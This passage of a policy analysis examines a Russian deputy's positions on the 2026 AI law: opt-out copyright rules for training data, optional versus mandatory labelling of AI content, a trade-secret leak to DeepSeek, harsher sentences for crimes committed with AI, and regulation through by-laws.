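If the publisher then adds a meta-tag, the Russian company has to stop or risk a claim, while the foreign company can ignore the tag as easily as it would have ignored a licence requirement. The law therefore still puts Russian companies at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than a licence requirement would. A login or a paywall would hinder both companies, but also ordinary readers. Russia could instead make respect for copyright a condition for offering a foreign model in the country. The government, however, had removed provisions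 that might have led to a ban on foreign models. Tkachev makes a reasonable case for helping Russian developers compete, but his argument is weak as a way to protect Russian content.

Rights holders objected that the law itself would give that content away. In early July the Russian Book Union, the National Federation of the Music Industry and the Association of Animated Film prepared letters to the prime minister, the Duma's speaker and other officials, SecurityLab reported, citing Коммерсантъ. The groups warned that Russia could become a free training ground for AI models and that authors would have less reason to create new works. They wanted the law to set licensing terms. The music federation added that models trained on songs and voices without permission can later imitate the artists, who receive no payment. Ведомости, a business daily, summed up the rights holders' complaint as a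 "skew" in favour of the technology giants.

The Big Data Association, an industry group, replied that rights holders keep control over what developers may use and that the law doesn't prevent a market in paid, high-quality datasets. This is true of material that owners have closed off, but a company has little reason to pay for an open archive it may use for free. An author whose work appears on someone else's website also may not control the tags there. Enforcement is difficult too, because outsiders can rarely see what a developer trained on.

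Tkachev's party leader, Nechaev, was closer to the rights holders' position. Three days before Tkachev spoke of the trap, Nechaev had said that developers should pay authors for the works they use, and the party had prepared an amendment. A duty to pay is the kind of firm rule that would bind Russian companies first. The two positions are compatible if Tkachev only wanted payment to come later, through the Civil Code, but he did not say so. He is not known to have commented on the amendment.

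The question returned to the Civil Code in November 2026, when the presidential council on civil legislation considered amendments to bring the rules on AI training into line with it, according to Парламентская газета. On 17 November the trade site Sostav reported that draft amendments offered several options for using authors' content in future but no compensation for training. Nine days later, rights holders were still demanding payment and developers were still warning of higher costs and restricted access to data, Ведомости reported.

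### Labelling

Tkachev applied the same reasoning to labels on AI-made text, images and video. Russians would label their content and foreigners would not, he told Вести, so there was no need to hurry. He described labelling under the law as a right, for which platforms must prepare the technical means. When the government filed the bill in June, Москва 24 reported that social networks might have to let authors label AI content, with an agreement setting the format and procedure.

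One objection to optional labels is that the people whose content most needs them won't use them. A fraudster, for example, has no reason to mark a fake video of someone's daughter asking for money as AI-made. Communist deputies filed a bill on 18 August that would require whoever provides access to a large model to add the label, whether or not the user wanted it, according to the state news agency РИА Новости. The government would set the label's format. The deputies hoped to protect people from disinformation and reduce crimes committed with AI-made material.

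Their approach would catch careless users and criminals who rely on ordinary Russian services. It would do little about foreign services beyond the reach of Russian regulators, or about people who run an open model on their own computers, so Tkachev is right that the coverage would be incomplete. He has less support for the idea that partial coverage is worse than none. A label costs a developer much less than a licence for a large archive, and Russian companies would lose little by adding it. He also said on 28 July that people increasingly trust technology without checking the source, which is a good reason to tell them when a machine made the content.

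### Company use

At the end of July, Агентство «Москва» asked Tkachev about a senior manager whom a Moscow engineering company had dismissed for disclosing trade secrets. According to the company, the manager had blind-copied work documents to a private email address and uploaded others from a protected internal system to DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot. A Moscow court refused to reinstate the manager.

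According to the agency's paraphrase, Tkachev saw no need for a separate law on companies' use of AI and thought ethical limits were enough. He said the case was about "corporate hygiene" in handling confidential documents, much like sending them over a social network. He expected the security services and closed parts of the economy to use sovereign models, and said that even there nobody should upload secret or restricted documents.

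He is probably right about this case. The harm would have been the same if the manager had used a foreign file-sharing site, and the company did not need an AI law to act. But the case is poor evidence that ethics is enough. The company relied on binding trade-secret and employment rules, which a court upheld, and an ethical code alone would not have given it grounds for dismissal.

Tkachev's comments were about leaked documents, a case where the company was also the victim. When an employer uses AI to reject job applicants or monitor staff, the people at risk are not the managers who write the ethical rules, and they can rely only on ordinary law. It is unclear whether Tkachev would also leave hiring and monitoring to ethics. In his May 2025 letter on medicine and education, he had asked for a legal right to refuse AI, so he did not think organisations' good intentions were always enough.

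### Crime

On 28 July Tkachev told Звезда, the Defence Ministry's television channel, that courts should treat the use of AI in a crime as an aggravating circumstance. In Russian criminal law, such a circumstance leads a court towards a harsher sentence within the range already set for the offence. Tkachev was supporting a proposal that the Investigative Committee, the federal agency that investigates serious crimes, had announced the same day.

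Tkachev pointed to fraudsters who fake the voices and faces of people's relatives, and to deepfakes that he attributed to a Ukrainian psychological operations centre. He said that a tool becomes a weapon in a criminal's hands, and compared AI to a pistol, which is normal at a shooting competition but an aggravating circumstance when used to kill someone. He argued that using AI to commit a crime should also be an aggravating circumstance. He cited a recent statement by OpenAI head Sam Altman that AI was approaching the "singularity", which Звезда explains as the point when a system becomes superintelligent and fully autonomous. Tkachev argued that criminals with such a tool would be far more dangerous.

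The comparison has some basis in law, because Article 63 of the Criminal Code already lists the use of weapons among aggravating circumstances. A cloned voice fits it fairly well, since it can deceive a victim who would have recognised a stranger, but using a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email hardly makes a fraudster more dangerous. *Цифровизация уголовного законодательства* (2025), an article in the law journal of Kutafin University in Moscow, argues that a digital method often does not make an offence more dangerous. On this view, a mention of the internet in criminal law should reflect a real difference in danger between the traditional crime and its digital counterpart.

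The reference to Altman fits poorly with the pistol comparison because a pistol has no autonomy. A longer sentence presupposes a person who chose to use the tool, so Tkachev's proposal would not apply if a fully autonomous system caused harm that no person intended. The harder questions would then be about whoever built or released the system.

Tkachev said he had already proposed the aggravating circumstance while the AI bill was being prepared. No text of that proposal is publicly known, and known accounts of the 2026 AI law mention no such rule. Deputies, possibly including Tkachev, had tried to amend Article 63 in 2025. *AI is not yet an aggravating factor*, a www1.ru article that cites the news channel Baza and does not name the deputies, reports that a draft government reply called their bill premature. According to the draft, AI and information technology needed a systematic approach,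 and isolated changes could create legal uncertainty. Ministries were still agreeing the text, so it may not have been the final answer. The government's view matters because deputies can't file Criminal Code amendments without its official opinion.

The Investigative Committee's bill covers much more than AI. BFM.ru's *VPN и нейросети станут отягчающим обстоятельством при совершении преступлений* (2026) quotes the new aggravating circumstance as committing a crime "using information and communication technologies, including artificial intelligence technologies". Read literally, this could include a threat sent by text message. The committee's chair, Alexander Bastrykin, told Interfax that the law had no such universal rule and that criminals could use these technologies even in murder or driving someone to suicide, Вести reported. The proposal also targets VPNs and proxy servers, which hide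 where a user is connecting from. Tkachev backed the initiative, but his quoted remarks concern only AI.

Bastrykin apparently meant the rule to cover only cases in which the technology was the main means of committing the crime, according to Звезда's *В СК решили считать ИИ и VPN отягчающим обстоятельством для преступников* (2026). The wording that BFM.ru quotes has no such limit, and without one the government's earlier worry about legal uncertainty still applies. The bill was a draft on 28 July, as Радио Свобода's *Бастрыкин хочет строже наказывать за преступления с ИИ и VPN* also reported, and there is no known report that anyone has since filed it in the Duma.

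Tkachev's argument about foreign developers applies here too, since many of the people he wants to punish, including the Ukrainian unit he named, are also outside the reach of Russian courts. But a strict copyright rule would make Russian companies' models more expensive, while longer sentences for fraudsters would cost those companies nothing. He seems willing to regulate AI strictly when the burden falls on criminals, but reluctant when it falls on the industry.

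### "Dynamic regulation"

Tkachev expected officials to fill in many of the law's articles through by-laws, an approach he called "dynamic regulation". He told Вести that everything is changing quickly and that here "we definitely must not slow down".

By-laws are easier to change than laws, which is useful because developers release new models every few months and a technical definition can soon be out of date. The threshold of 1 billion parameters for a large foundation model is in the law itself, so raising it would take three readings in the Duma, the approval of the upper house and the president's signature. The government can revise the detailed criteria for a national model with a new resolution.

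However, the Duma can move faster than the ministry. It passed the 2026 AI law 13 days after receiving it, while the ministry took until late November to publish its draft by-laws. During those months, companies did not know which models would qualify. By-laws save time mainly when officials need to correct an existing rule.

In exchange, deputies lose their vote on matters that may be more important than the law's general principles, such as which fields to reserve for sovereign and national models. Public consultation is a partial substitute for that vote. Business objections changed the ministry's draft considerably in the spring, but rights holders complained that the bill did not reflect their April comments. Officials can choose which objections to accept without having to defend the choice in a recorded vote.

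By-laws also can't do everything Tkachev wants. The government can't use them to override the Civil Code, where he placed the copyright question, or to add an aggravating circumstance to the Criminal Code. They are better suited to technical matters such as tests, documentation and data formats than to setting prison terms or deciding whether authors get paid.

Tkachev joined the Duma's AI committee on 17 November, as Парламентская газета reported, and has made no known public statements about AI regulation since.
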